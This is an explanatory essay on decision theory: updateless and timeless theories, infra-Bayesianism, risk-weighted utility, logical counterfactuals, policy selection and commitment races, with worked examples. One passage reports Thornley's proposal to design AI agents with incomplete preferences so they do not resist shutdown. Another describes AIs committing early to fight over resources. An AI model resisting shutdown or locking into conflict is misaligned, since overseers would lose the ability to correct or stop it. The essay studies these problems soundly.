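An updateless Emma ranks the two policies by their worst cases before the draw, and she sticks with black. Her choice of policy is well defined, since each policy has a worst-case value and one of them is highest. Choosing a policy also lets her hedge. Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, used a bag of 200 numbered cards, half odd and half even. Each half had 33 red cards and 67 that were blue or yellow, in the same unknown proportion. A bettor who chooses blue for odd cards and yellow for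 even ones has a 33.5% chance of winning whatever the proportion is, compared with 33% for red. But once they learn that the card is odd, their chance of winning with blue may be as low as 1%.

The 157 people in the experiment, who could win €10, chose colours before and after learning whether the card was odd or even. About a third of them were averse to unknown odds. People in this group abandoned their earlier choice about twice as often as they violated separability, so most people with preferences like Emma's don't keep to a policy by default. (Each person saw only one of the two possible signals, so the experimenters had to assume that they would have treated the other one alike.)

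According to Hanany and Klibanoff, if Emma keeps to black, she should update only some of her probability distributions after hearing "not yellow". Here she could keep those with at least 30 black balls, which make black at least as likely as red. But if yellow had paid nothing, she would have planned to bet on red, and she would have needed to keep the distributions with at most 30 black balls instead.

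Hanany and Klibanoff show that she can't always avoid this by treating red and black as equally likely in both cases. Suppose she can also choose to receive $50 for certain if the ball isn't yellow. Her plans stay the same, but to carry them out she must now believe that black has a chance of at least 5/9 in one case, and that red does in the other. So after the same news about the same urn, her beliefs must depend on what she would have won on yellow. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* extends the approach to several other theories of choice under unknown odds.

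### Infra-Bayesianism

Emma could also keep all her distributions and remember what each one implied about yellow. If there are *b* black balls, yellow was going to bring her $60 − *b* on average. Betting on black adds $*b*, for a total of $60 whatever *b* is. Betting on red adds $30, and the total might be as low as $30, so she still prefers black.

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and choice that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), uses this kind of bookkeeping. An agent is smaller than the world it lives in, so it can't hold a complete description of that world, which would have to include the agent itself. The agent's hypotheses therefore describe only some property of the world, such as "every other bit is a 0". Each hypothesis corresponds to a set of probability distributions, and the agent values a policy under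 that hypothesis by the worst distribution in the set. The agent may still weight the hypotheses differently, so it doesn't simply prepare for the worst thing imaginable.

*Belief functions and decision theory*, the part of the series about choice, proves that an agent that keeps track of the branches that didn't happen will never disapprove of its earlier plan. But to update this way, the agent must know what it would have done in those branches.

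So far this covers urns and coins, where nobody predicts the agent. To bring in predictors, Kosoy and Appel use what they call the Nirvana trick. They imagine a separate world for each policy, in which the predictor expects the agent to follow that policy. If the agent ever acts contrary to the prediction, it receives an infinite reward, called Nirvana. In Newcomb's problem this gives:

| Policy | Predictor expects one box | Predictor expects both |
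|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana |
| Take both | Nirvana | $1,000 |

The worst case for one-boxing is $1,000,000 and the worst case for two-boxing is $1,000, so the agent takes one box. Nirvana, which nobody has to believe in, is included only so that a false prediction is never the worst case. The agent therefore compares policies as if the predictor had foreseen each of them correctly.

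The trick doesn't always work in this simple form. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and an infallible predictor fills box B only if she expects the agent to take just that box when it sees that B is full. One policy is to take only B if it's full and both boxes if it's empty. In the worst case, the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both boxes when B is full, so she leaves B empty, and the agent takes both and gets $1,000. It never reaches Nirvana, because it never sees a full box and so can't prove her wrong. Always taking both boxes also guarantees $1,000, so the agent has no reason to prefer the first policy.

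If the predictor makes even rare mistakes, the problem disappears. She will sometimes fill the box by accident, and the agent will then take only that box. Any chance of an infinite reward, however small, keeps this world from being the worst case.

*Belief functions and decision theory* uses the word "pseudocausal" for problems that the simple form can handle. These include:

- Newcomb's problem with an opaque box
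- counterfactual mugging, since the coin lands tails half the time and the agent can then refute a prediction that it won't pay
- the termite letter
- Death in Damascus, in which Death predicts where the agent will flee to and the agent can pay for a coin toss to escape him
- the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, provided that the predictor can err.

A perfect predictor causes trouble only when the agent must make a good situation worse in order to reach it. Paying an infallible driver in Parfit's hitchhiker seems to be such a case, because an agent wrongly expected to refuse stays in the desert and never gets to pay. Refusing an infallible blackmailer causes no trouble, because the agent is making a bad situation worse so that it won't arise.

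*Belief functions and decision theory* also gives a stronger version, in which Nirvana can have an infinitesimal chance even where its ordinary probability is zero. This version also handles the perfect transparent predictor. An agent that uses it and knows which problem it faces chooses exactly as a UDT agent would, provided that what the agent would do in the very distant future has little effect on the present. If the agent can't tell which of several problems it faces, it picks the policy with the best worst case across those problems.

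In an interview on AXRP (2021), an AI alignment research podcast, Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves" the paradoxes for which UDT was invented. The theorem supports this only for an agent that already has the right hypothesis. For this reason, the series calls its own analysis "cheating, in a sense". A much more interesting question, according to the series, is whether an agent that starts with a broad range of hypotheses could learn what kind of problem it keeps facing. Another version of the theory replaces infinite reward with the highest ordinary reward, received forever. This version connects better with learning but covers fewer problems. As set out in the series, neither version covers agents that forget what they have seen, because both assume that the agent knows its own history.

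### Risk-weighted utility

Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted utility, like Dana's ranking, uses definite probabilities but gives extra weight to bad outcomes. To value a prospect, an agent starts with the value of its worst outcome. For each step up to a better outcome, she adds the size of the step multiplied by a weight, which depends on her chance of doing at least that well. An expected-utility maximiser uses that chance as the weight. A cautious agent might use the square of the chance, so that a 50% chance has a weight of 25%.

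Fay does this, and her utility is equal to her money. She can bet on a fair coin, winning $200 on heads and losing $100 on tails. The bet gains $50 on average, but she values it at −$100 + 0.25 × $300 = −$25, so she refuses it.

If she considers such bets as a package, two are worth −$12.50 to her but three are worth $9.38, so she would accept three. A package of a hundred is worth about $4,155, and her chance of losing money on it is less than one in a thousand. But if she judges each bet as it arrives, she'll refuse all hundred. By her own standards, she does better to choose a policy for the whole series.

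It isn't clear how much else she should include. Suppose a separate coin toss will decide whether Fay inherits $10,000, and she can make one $100 bet after learning the result. Before the toss, she values her possible plans as follows.

| Plan | Value to Fay |
|---|---|
| Never bet | $2,500.00 |
| Bet either way | $2,512.50 |
| Bet only if she inherits | $2,493.75 |
| Bet only if she doesn't inherit | $2,518.75 |

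The best plan is to bet only if she doesn't inherit. Considered by itself, the bet gives her a 50% chance of winning, which has a weight of 25%. But before the toss, the plan gives her a 75% chance of either inheriting or winning the bet. Inheriting would leave her at least as well off as winning the bet, so her chance of doing at least that well has a weight of 56%. If she loses the toss and considers only what is left, the bet is worth −$25 again and she'll refuse it. To carry out her best plan, she must let the inheritance she missed affect her choice.

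With enough background risk of this sort, Fay behaves almost like an expected-utility maximiser in small matters. If her fortunes could vary widely, a small bet unrelated to them is worth nearly its average payoff to her. She'd still be cautious about gambles that could change her life, and pay extra for insurance that helps her when things are going badly.

Risk-weighted utility can rank any prospects, but it doesn't specify whether they should cover a single bet, a year or a lifetime. Under updateless decision theory, an agent who ranks prospects this way should include everything that her prior beliefs leave open, but then it is hard for her to take account of everything else that could have happened to her.

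The whole that a timeless agent evaluates can also include other people's choices. Suppose three copies of Fay each face the $100 bet with their own coin, and each cares about their total winnings. A Fay who reasons causally and expects the others to refuse will refuse too, because her own bet is worth −$25. A timeless Fay reasons that her decision determines all three, and she accepts because the three bets together are worth $9.38.

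### Incomplete preferences

Emma and Fay can put a number on every policy, but Grace can't, because her preferences are incomplete. Thornley (2025) gives an example of such preferences in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*. Somebody may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but still prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Here, having no preference can't mean that two flavours are equally good, because then both mints would be as good as pistachio, and therefore as good as each other. So no assignment of utilities fits these preferences.

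An agent like this may have no highest-value policy to choose, but she can rule out any policy if she prefers an available alternative. Suppose Grace has a voucher for mint with chips. A vendor will offer to swap it for pistachio, and if she accepts, he'll offer to swap the pistachio for plain mint. She has three policies: keep the voucher, swap once, or swap twice. She can rule out swapping twice, because she prefers mint with chips to plain mint. The other two are undominated, meaning she doesn't prefer any available policy to them, and she may choose either.

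If she considers each offer separately, she may accept both and end up with plain mint, which is worse than what she started with, because each time she has no preference between what she holds and what the vendor offers. To avoid this, she only needs to remember what she has given up and refuse anything worse. Once she has swapped for pistachio, she should turn down the plain mint, even though she has no preference between the two.

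Thornley wants to give artificial agents incomplete preferences so that they won't resist being shut down. They would prefer some lives to others of the same length but have no preferences between lives of different lengths, so they would have no reason to give anything up for a longer or shorter one. He answers the worry that such agents could be exploited by appealing to resolute choice, which means making a plan and sticking to it. He argues that a designer only needs to know whether an agent *can* do this, not whether it is rational, and that an agent obviously can. Bales suspects that exploitation does support completeness if our aim is to predict how an advanced AI would behave. The two views may be compatible, because if Grace chooses an undominated policy and carries it out, an observer who sees only her choices may be able to describe them with complete preferences that she doesn't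 have.

Incomplete preferences remove one of UDT's advantages over resolute choice, that the agent needn't remember a plan. If Grace works out her policies again halfway through, she may pick a different undominated one, and her earlier and later actions together may follow a policy she had ruled out. To avoid this, she has to remember her selection or always break ties in the same way. If she has copies and each breaks ties at random, two of them may choose different policies, so neither can treat her own choice as determining the other's.

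This problem will arise more often with larger policies. In counterfactual mugging, everything is in dollars, so Grace can compare paying with refusing. Suppose instead that on tails Omega asks her to miss her daughter's wedding, and on heads it would have given her money. If she has no preference between an even chance of each and having neither, both policies are undominated. She can use TDT or UDT to work out what depends on her choice, but neither theory gives her a way to compare a wedding with money.

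Some gaps in an agent's preferences close with experience. A commenter on *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options*, an essay about the forms that minds might take, gives the example of designing a vase. You may want it to be light, strong, cheap and beautiful, but you can't say how you would trade these off until you've held several designs. A person who chose a policy for her whole life today would have to settle many such trade-offs before she knew what she wanted. She could instead plan to follow whatever preferences she later forms, but then she would need a way to tell whether she had learned what she wants or been talked into it.

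### Economies and other groups

In the same essay, *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, Anna Salamon asks whether every capable mind must come to maximise a fixed utility function. She offers an economy as a possible counterexample, and credits the idea to Garrabrant. An economy has no fixed utility function, because people with different aims gain and lose money. It also violates independence, but it still becomes more effective at shaping its surroundings over time.

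A very small economy shows how the violation happens. Hugo has $120 and Iris has $100, and both want a plot of land that will go to the highest bidder. Hugo would plant an orchard on it, and Iris would build a workshop. With no other risks, Hugo outbids Iris and the economy produces an orchard.

Now suppose there is a 50% chance of a flood, which would ruin the plot and damage Hugo's house. Before they know whether it will flood, he and Iris agree that she will pay him $40 if it does and he will pay her $40 if it doesn't. If there is no flood, she has $140 and he has $80, and the economy produces a workshop. The economy preferred the orchard to the workshop, but its preference reverses when we mix both with the same chance of a flood.

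Neither Hugo nor Iris has made a mistake, since Hugo has more money when he needs it most and Iris gets more influence in dry years. But in a dry year, Hugo would like his $40 back. If he could always get it back, Iris would never have agreed to insure him, so the economy relies on courts to make people keep their agreements. A single updateless agent would keep to the policy without enforcement.

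Salamon calls economies only a "maybe-example". She knows of no mathematics that explains how an economy could protect itself from invaders, thieves or people who would subvert its central bank. She also knows of none that explains how an expected-utility maximiser could stop parts of its own mind from acquiring new goals, so she thinks the two may be equal in this respect.

A group with fixed members can at least rank its options. Garrabrant has explored ranking them by a geometric average, which for two people means multiplying their expected utilities and taking the square root. Suppose Hugo and Iris eat out together, and an Italian meal gives him a utility of 10 and her 1, while a Thai meal gives him 1 and her 9. The geometric average is about 3.2 for Italian and 3 for Thai, so as a couple they prefer Italian. A coin toss between the two gives them expected utilities of 5.5 and 5, with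 a geometric average of about 5.2, so they prefer the toss to either meal. This violates independence, which requires anyone who prefers Italian to Thai to also prefer a guaranteed Italian meal to a coin toss between the two.

If the coin lands on Thai, they are back to 3 and would prefer to toss again, much like the parent with one car. So they need to choose a policy before the toss and keep to it. They also gain from planning several evenings at once. If they choose each meal separately and have no coin, they'll eat Italian every night. Taking turns over two evenings gives each of them the same average as the coin toss, and they prefer that to Italian every night.

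The ranking depends on where each person's utility scale starts, though. If we add 10 to all of Iris's utilities, her preferences between gambles don't change. But Italian now gets about 10.5 and the coin toss about 9.1, so they eat Italian every night. A group that averages this way has to agree on what counts as zero for each member, perhaps what each would get if they failed to agree on anything. A person who tried to average her own conflicting motives would have the same difficulty.

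A couple who decide together have a joint procedure whose output a predictor could forecast, so they can choose as if they were settling that forecast. In a large economy, no one makes the overall decision. Each trader settles her own choices and those of anyone who reasons as she does, but the rest depends on people who may reason differently. Even if every trader followed TDT, the economy might give in to a blackmailer whom a single timeless agent would have refused.

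## What a reasoner with limited computing power can adopt

Unlike the agents in the examples so far, real agents can't work out everything that follows from their beliefs. In Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, somebody offers you £100 to find the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic you already accept, so an ideal reasoner would be certain of it at once. Real agents also have limited memory. An agent with opinions on just 50 independent yes-or-no questions may need a separate probability for each of more than a quadrillion combinations of answers.

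Expected-utility theory is fairly compatible with limited computing power, because it is a standard for which act to choose and doesn't require anyone to calculate. Someone who brushes her teeth out of habit may be maximising expected utility without thinking about it. When calculation is necessary, computer scientists simplify it by treating many facts as independent, looking only a few steps ahead and calculating more when more is at stake. These methods approximate a well-defined quantity, although nobody can compute it exactly.

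A TDT agent needs everything that an expected-utility maximiser needs, and it must also know what would be different if its own procedure had a different output. More computing power wouldn't be enough, because nobody has fully defined what the agent is supposed to compute.

CDT has a milder version of this difficulty. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a CDT agent has to identify "its action" in a world made of transistors or neurons. A TDT agent must also recognise every other physical process that runs its algorithm, even if the algorithm is disguised or written in another programming language.

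### Supposing that one's output is different

Suppose an agent is a program that returns "both boxes" when given a description of Newcomb's problem, and the predictor has run the same program. To evaluate the alternative, the agent must work out what would follow if the program returned "one box". But what a program returns for a given input is a mathematical fact, so supposing that this one returns "one box" is like supposing that 123 × 456 is 56,089, when it is 56,088.

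We can describe a consistent world in which it rained yesterday, even if it didn't, but no consistent arithmetic makes 123 × 456 equal to 56,089. If we suppose that it does and keep all the usual rules, we can derive that 0 = 1, and then anything else. So we have to drop some of the rules, and there is no accepted way to choose which. For example, we could keep the rule that 124 × 456 is 456 more than 123 × 456, which would make it 56,545, or we could keep its usual value of 56,544. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2014 that no satisfactory theory of these suppositions, called *logical counterfactuals*, existed yet, and Yudkowsky and Soares still had none in 2017.

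An agent that is still deciding doesn't know its output, so it can treat the output as an open question. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of UDT that does this by searching for proofs. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and adopts the first policy for which it can prove "if my procedure returns this policy, this outcome follows". In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, it finds no proof that any policy brings $1,001,000, but it can prove that one-boxing brings $1,000,000, so it takes one box. It doesn't need to locate its copies first, because locating them is part of the proof.

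This method needs unlimited time, and it works only when the agent can prove that a policy leads to a good outcome, which is difficult if chance is involved. It can also give wrong answers about other programs. Suppose the options high, medium and low pay $3, $2 and $1, and a program always returns "low". The search can prove that the program doesn't return "medium". In logic, a false assumption implies everything, so the search can also prove that the program would get $3 if it returned "medium". If the search tries medium before high, it will recommend medium.

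It can't make this mistake about itself. If it could prove that it wouldn't choose medium, it could also prove that medium leads to the best outcome, so it would choose medium. The method therefore still works, but it doesn't explain what *would* happen if a program did something it doesn't do. Abram Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, doubts that there is one correct explanation. We can imagine putting different agents into Newcomb's problem because we look at it from outside, but for an agent inside the problem, things are simply the way they are.

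### Opponents who are almost copies

It is also unclear how much a near-copy's output changes with one's own. In the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an opponent who does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Cooperating yields 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 on average, and defecting yields 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent should cooperate.

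This example specifies how the opponent's choice depends on the agent's. An agent that had only seen its opponent make the same choice in 80% of past games would know much less. Two unrelated players who each cooperate 89% of the time also make the same choice in about 80% of their games, even though neither would change its choice if the other did.

The agent needs to know the probability *s* that the opponent's choice would change with its own. Cooperating gains 1 if the opponent's choice would change and loses 1 if it wouldn't, so the agent should cooperate only if *s* is above 50%. Comparing the two programs line by line doesn't reveal *s*, because deleting a single "not" can reverse a program's choices, and a program that shares no code with the agent's may always make the same choice.

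### Which beliefs to start from

An updateless agent also needs a prior. Standard probability theory can't supply one for a bounded reasoner, an agent that can't work out all the consequences of what it believes. As *Logical Induction* explains, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Anyone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must therefore be certain of every theorem, including those nobody has proved yet. *Logical Induction* instead proposes a kind of market in which programs bet on mathematical claims and the prices serve as probabilities. The prices become reliable in the long run, but the early ones have almost no guarantees.

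Suppose Omega uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin, with an even digit counting as heads. Before you calculate the digit, you think it is equally likely to be odd or even, so a policy of paying is worth $4,950. Then you find that it is odd, which means you could never have won the $10,000. An agent that still pays is *logically updateless*, meaning that it follows the policy that was best before it did the calculation.

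One reason to want this is that being able to calculate more can leave an agent worse off. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem has far more computing power than the predictor. It can simulate her, find out whether box B is full, and then take both boxes because the contents are settled. She can't match its calculations, but she can work out that it will do this, so she leaves box B empty. If the agent had committed to taking only box B before simulating her, it would have received $1,000,000.

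Soares and Fallenstein describe a game with a similar result. A person and an agent that can predict her each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each receives the number of dollars they wrote; otherwise both get nothing. The person has heard that the agent is a very good predictor, so she writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1.

But early beliefs contain mistakes. If Omega came back every week about the same digit of π, a logically updateless agent would pay $100 every week forever, for the sake of an outcome it had long known to be impossible. A broad prior could also include, for example, a world whose inhabitants give large rewards to agents for refusing Omega in ours. An agent that gave that world enough weight would keep refusing, even after it became clear that it didn't live there.

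One suggested compromise is for the agent to bargain between the possibilities. Suppose Omega will come five times and the agent has $500. If the agent maximises the product of its final wealth in the two cases, it pays twice rather than three times, because $300 × $20,500 is slightly more than $200 × $30,500.

In the discussion of Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Yudkowsky objected that updatelessness has never meant refusing to learn. An updateless agent can take in any information and react to it as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that the past self must still decide which information should affect which actions. Making an action depend on more information lets the agent respond better to its circumstances, but may also make the agent easier to exploit. Soto thinks no rule can settle this trade-off for every agent, whatever its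 beliefs.

A commenter there proposed that agents should update on their computations but not on their observations. Such an agent pays Omega when Omega uses a coin, but not when Omega uses a digit of π that the agent has calculated, and it never has a reason to avoid thinking. It still does badly against the weaker predictor it can simulate, and the commenter accepted losses of this kind. Soto answered that the distinction between computing and observing may not be sharp, and that other agents might gain an advantage by ignoring it. It isn't obvious, for example, whether reading 56,088 off a calculator is an observation or a computation.

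### Choosing a policy before thinking further

In Demski's proposal, *policy selection*, the agent thinks briefly and chooses a policy for how to use its later conclusions. It then thinks for as long as it likes and does what the policy prescribes. With the weaker predictor, the agent chooses its policy before it can simulate her. It can already see that she will be able to work out its policy, so it commits to taking one box whatever it later calculates. It also pays Omega, provided it could not calculate the digit of π in the time it had to choose a policy.

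The agent has to choose at the right time. If it chooses too late, it already knows the digit, and if it chooses too early, its beliefs may be nonsense. Demski offers no principle for finding the right moment and calls the method "a dirty trick". Soto argues in the comments that there can't be a general principle, because to know when to stop learning, the agent would already need to know which information it should act on.

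Policy selection may also fail in a problem called Troll Bridge. An agent sometimes acts at random to learn. A troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it during one of these experiments, but not if it crosses deliberately. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying put is worth 5, and being blown up is worth 0. If the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion, it would cross only as an experiment, so crossing would lead to an explosion. By a result in logic called Löb's theorem, the agent can use this circular argument to prove that crossing leads to an explosion. It therefore never crosses deliberately, although it would be safe if it did.

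According to Demski, policy selection only delays this, because an agent that takes longer and longer to choose its policies will eventually find the proof. He hadn't checked the argument in detail, and a commenter doubted it.

Demski is more pessimistic in a later essay, *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*. Thinking longer is a kind of updating, which UDT is supposed to avoid. For policy selection to work well, the agent's early beliefs must at least be good enough for it to realise how poor they are, and no known method ensures this. Building a logically updateless agent directly has also proved difficult. The design in *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* failed because it was based on a confusion between being updateless about which mathematical theory holds and being updateless about what particular computations return.

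### Revising the starting point

An agent's early beliefs may also leave out some possibilities. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin propose that an agent which thinks of a new possibility should revise its prior to what it should have been from the start. It should then switch to the policy that was best by the revised prior, among those consistent with its past actions.

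One example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. Jane gets 0 if only the other driver swerves, −1 if only she does, and −10 if they crash. The other driver moves first and can predict how she will respond. If she would swerve on seeing him dare, he dares, and if she would dare regardless, he swerves. So Jane decides to dare whatever he does.

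Then she sees him dare. It occurs to her for the first time that some drivers are reckless and dare no matter what they expect her to do. Let *c* be the probability she should have given at the start to his being one of them. At that point, always daring was worth −10 × *c*, and swerving in response to daring was worth −1. Jane should now swerve if *c* is above 10%. If it is below 10%, she should dare and accept the crash, even though an agent that updated on what it saw would swerve.

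An ordinary predictor can exploit her willingness to consider new possibilities. If he foresees that seeing him dare will make her think of reckless drivers and swerve, he will dare. She could prevent this by ignoring new possibilities whenever considering them would let somebody exploit her, but then she would crash into every reckless driver. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid exploitation and follow the policy its revised prior recommends. They prefer to follow the revised prior.

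A commenter on *Open-minded updatelessness* objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up some of its value. Macé and colleagues answered that Jane loses nothing according to the prior she now thinks she should have had. That seems right, but it depends heavily on the revised prior, and they leave open how she should choose it. She has to decide what probability she should have given to reckless drivers before she saw one dare, although she thought of them only because she saw it. If what she saw influences that probability, she is no longer updateless. Sterkenburg and de Heide found a related problem for learning in general. An agent that adds hypotheses as it learns can lose the usual guarantee that its beliefs will converge on the truth, though they offer a method that preserves a version of that guarantee.

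### Racing to commit

In ordinary Chicken, a driver can win by throwing her steering wheel out of the window before the other driver does. Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) that agents who care only about consequences will often be in this position, because each gives in to commitments it learns about and gains by making its own first. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so these agents have a reason to become updateless as soon as possible. An agent comes first if others take its commitment into account before they make their own, regardless of the clock time at which it commits.

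Demski describes a meeting between two updateless agents as a race to make the least informed decision. Their task is harder than choosing a single act, because they must choose among policies, which far outnumber acts, and they have less time to think.

If two agents each commit before learning about the other, they may both lose. Suppose two AIs will have to divide a resource, and each commits early to fight anyone who demands more than a fair share. Their definitions of fairness differ slightly, and each AI's definition gives it 55%. When they meet, their demands total 110%, so they fight. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AIs, still treats such incompatible demands as an open danger. It adds that commitments can help agents cooperate, for example if each commits to cooperate only with those who have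 made the same commitment.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an artificial superintelligence could avoid simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. He now claims only that his method might stop a small overlap between demands from leading to disaster.

Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first learned of the idea. He writes that he is now glad he couldn't actually commit to anything then.

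### When a rough judgement is enough

In a discussion of *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories*, a commenter worried that an approximation of a timeless theory might not keep the benefits of the ideal. The worry is reasonable because predictors can make small errors expensive. Suppose a predictor knows exactly how reliable an agent's reasoning is, and fills box B only if she is at least 95% sure that the agent will take only box B. An agent that one-boxes 96% of the time gets $1,000,040 on average. An agent that one-boxes 90% of the time always finds box B empty and gets $100 on average. In most ordinary choices, the second agent would do only slightly worse than the first.

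A bounded reasoner can often rely on a rough judgement that a predictor is modelling its choice. Let *s* again be the probability that the other party's behaviour would change with one's own choice. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is better when *s* is above about 0.1%, the same threshold as for ACDT's extra arrow. A reasoner can be that confident about a predictor that has run its code without having a theory of logical counterfactuals. In the prisoner's dilemma above, cooperating is better only when *s* is above 50%, and a rough guess about whether it is could easily be wrong.

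A predictor's overall record can also mislead. *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* points out that real predictors won't be equally accurate about people who decide in different ways. A predictor may be right 99% of the time about people who go with their first instinct and no better than chance about people who try to apply TDT. Someone in the second group who relied on the overall record would be far too confident that the prediction depended on her choice.

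The rough judgement can be expensive. Suppose a criminal locks the files of Kate's small firm and demands $20,000. Losing the files would cost her $50,000. He claims to have studied her firm and to know she will pay. Kate remembers the researcher with the virus, who attacks only when she expects the agent to pay. Kate concludes that the criminal is modelling her choice, and she refuses.

Let *s* be the probability that he would have left her alone if she were someone who refuses. Leaving aside what her payment might encourage, she loses $20,000 if her policy is to pay and an average of (1 − *s*) × $50,000 if her policy is to refuse. Refusing is better only if *s* is above 60%. If one such criminal in five studies his victims and the rest attack every firm they can reach, *s* is 20% and refusing costs $40,000 on average. The claim in his message is hardly evidence, because a criminal who had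 never heard of her firm could send the same message. Once she has firmly decided to refuse, the attack suggests that he wasn't modelling her, since a criminal who could predict her would have chosen somebody else.

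## How far human choices are predicted by or correlated with others

Kate's refusal cost her money because the criminal probably hadn't modelled her choice. Anyone who adopts TDT has to judge whether the people she deals with have modelled her choices. TDT and CDT differ only when something depends on a choice without being caused by it. If such links between people are rare or weak, adopting TDT will seldom change what anybody should do.

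Ordinary reputation is easily mistaken for a link of this kind. Suppose Leo has borrowed $1,000 from his colleague Maria, who is about to emigrate and has no way to make him repay. He may repay because, if he didn't, his other colleagues would hear about it and stop lending to him. A CDT agent cares about this too, because losing future loans would be an effect of not paying.

But Maria may also have wondered, before lending the money, whether Leo would repay someone who couldn't make him. If she would have refused the loan had she expected him to keep the money, her prediction puts him in the position of Parfit's hitchhiker. Or suppose they will never meet again, and each is deciding whether to post back something that belongs to the other. If they think alike, Leo may expect Maria to return his things only if he returns hers, even though neither has tried to predict the other. TDT takes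 account of both the prediction and the shared reasoning, which CDT ignores.

In practice, prediction is hard to separate from reputation, since Maria probably formed her opinion of Leo by watching him. A CDT agent who expects to need loans will behave well in front of possible lenders. CDT and timeless decision theory disagree only once Leo has the money and can no longer affect what Maria thought of him.

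### People reading one another

In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld counts Nate Soares among those who think this kind of reasoning matters in daily life. Soares starts from the fact that people can't fully control what others learn about them. We form an impression of a stranger almost at once, often before he speaks, and we notice expressions and tones of voice he didn't intend. If he would have given different signals had he been going to act differently, anyone who acts on those signals puts him in a version of Newcomb's problem. People even seek out such situations, since they like to get to know someone before hiring him or sharing a flat with him.

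For example, suppose Nina can behave boldly or timidly in a job interview. If the interviewer's first impression is that she is confident, he will give her the job, worth $100,000, however she behaves. If he thinks she is shy, timid behaviour gets her nothing, and bold behaviour gets her laughed at, which is as bad as losing $10. Once the interview has begun, she can't change his first impression, so according to CDT boldness gains her nothing and may cost her $10. But if candidates who are going to be timid also look shy when they walk in, everyone who reasons this way looks shy and fails to get the job.

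A reader objected that Nina might instead look shy because she hates being laughed at. Her looks and behaviour would still usually match, but deciding to be bold wouldn't make her look any more confident, and she would lose the $10 for nothing. Her situation would then resemble the smoking lesion rather than Newcomb's problem. The reader thought the same might be true of trust. A man's values may affect how he talks about "suckers" and, separately, whether he repays his debts. Friends who judge him by his talk will often be right, but a different decision about one debt wouldn't have changed how he talked.

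Another reader made the point with a parable. A billionaire interviews each of his guests for hours and then offers them two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1. The other holds $1,000 if he predicted that the guest would take only that box, and otherwise nothing. Of his 463 past guests, 185 took one box and left with $216 on average, while 278 took both and left with $113. His records show that he ignores every answer except whether the guest believes in God, and fills the box only for believers. A guest who learns this should take both boxes despite those averages, because the forecast depends on the guest's religion and not on how the guest chooses between boxes.

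Soares accepted the distinction and revised his argument to require that a different choice would have been accompanied by different signals. His examples don't establish how often human judgements of character meet this condition, which is an empirical question.

He also grants that people usually cope with such situations without any special decision theory, because they care about honour and fairness and don't want to cheat someone who has trusted them. He thinks the people who would benefit most are like two acquaintances of his who can't hold down jobs. Both think reliability is for suckers, both blame bad luck, and neither can appear reliable while behaving unreliably. But CDT would also recommend that they reform, since becoming reliable would cause future employers to think better of them. TDT gives them an additional reason only when they deal with people who have already formed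 an impression of them.

Coelho (2025) argues in *Against Newcomb* that Newcomb's problem never happens. On his account, the interpretation that makes the problem resemble real life stops it from being a decision problem, and the best interpretation makes it irrelevant to real life. He may be right about Nozick's puzzle, with its almost infallible predictor. But TDT and CDT can also recommend different choices in much more ordinary cases, where somebody judges character only a little better than chance.

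### How good a judge the driver has to be

Suppose the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker predicts correctly only 54% of the time, both for passengers who would pay the $1,000 and for those who wouldn't. Let *R* be the value of the rescue in dollars, and let being left behind have a value of zero.

- someone who would pay: 0.54 × (*R* − $1,000)
- someone who wouldn't pay: 0.46 × *R*

Paying is the better policy if 0.08 × *R* is more than $540, which means the rescue must be worth more than $6,750. Most people value their lives at far more than that, so even this driver predicts well enough to make paying worthwhile.

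The required value rises steeply as her accuracy approaches 50%.

| Driver's accuracy | Rescue must be worth more than |
|---|---|
| 99% | $1,010 |
| 75% | $1,500 |
| 60% | $3,000 |
| 54% | $6,750 |
| 51% | $25,500 |
| 50% | Paying is never the better policy |

Most favours are worth much less than a life. If Maria's $1,000 loan let Leo avoid a loss of $1,500, the arithmetic would be the same as for a rescue worth $1,500, so she would have to predict people like him correctly more than 75% of the time to give him a reason to repay her. Leo can't assume that someone who predicts well enough to give a hitchhiker a reason to pay also predicts well enough to give him a reason to repay a small loan.

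The accuracy figure doesn't measure how trusting the driver is. A driver who meets equal numbers of payers and non-payers, and rescues 90% of the payers and 82% of the others, is also right 54% of the time. Being a payer is then better only if rescue is worth more than $11,250. A suspicious driver who rescues 18% of payers and 10% of the others is equally accurate, but rescue need only be worth more than $2,250. Being a payer raises the chance of rescue by 8 percentage points in both cases, but the payer hands over $1,000 every time she is rescued, and the trusting driver would usually have rescued her anyway. A disposition to pay is therefore, surprisingly, more worthwhile among suspicious people.

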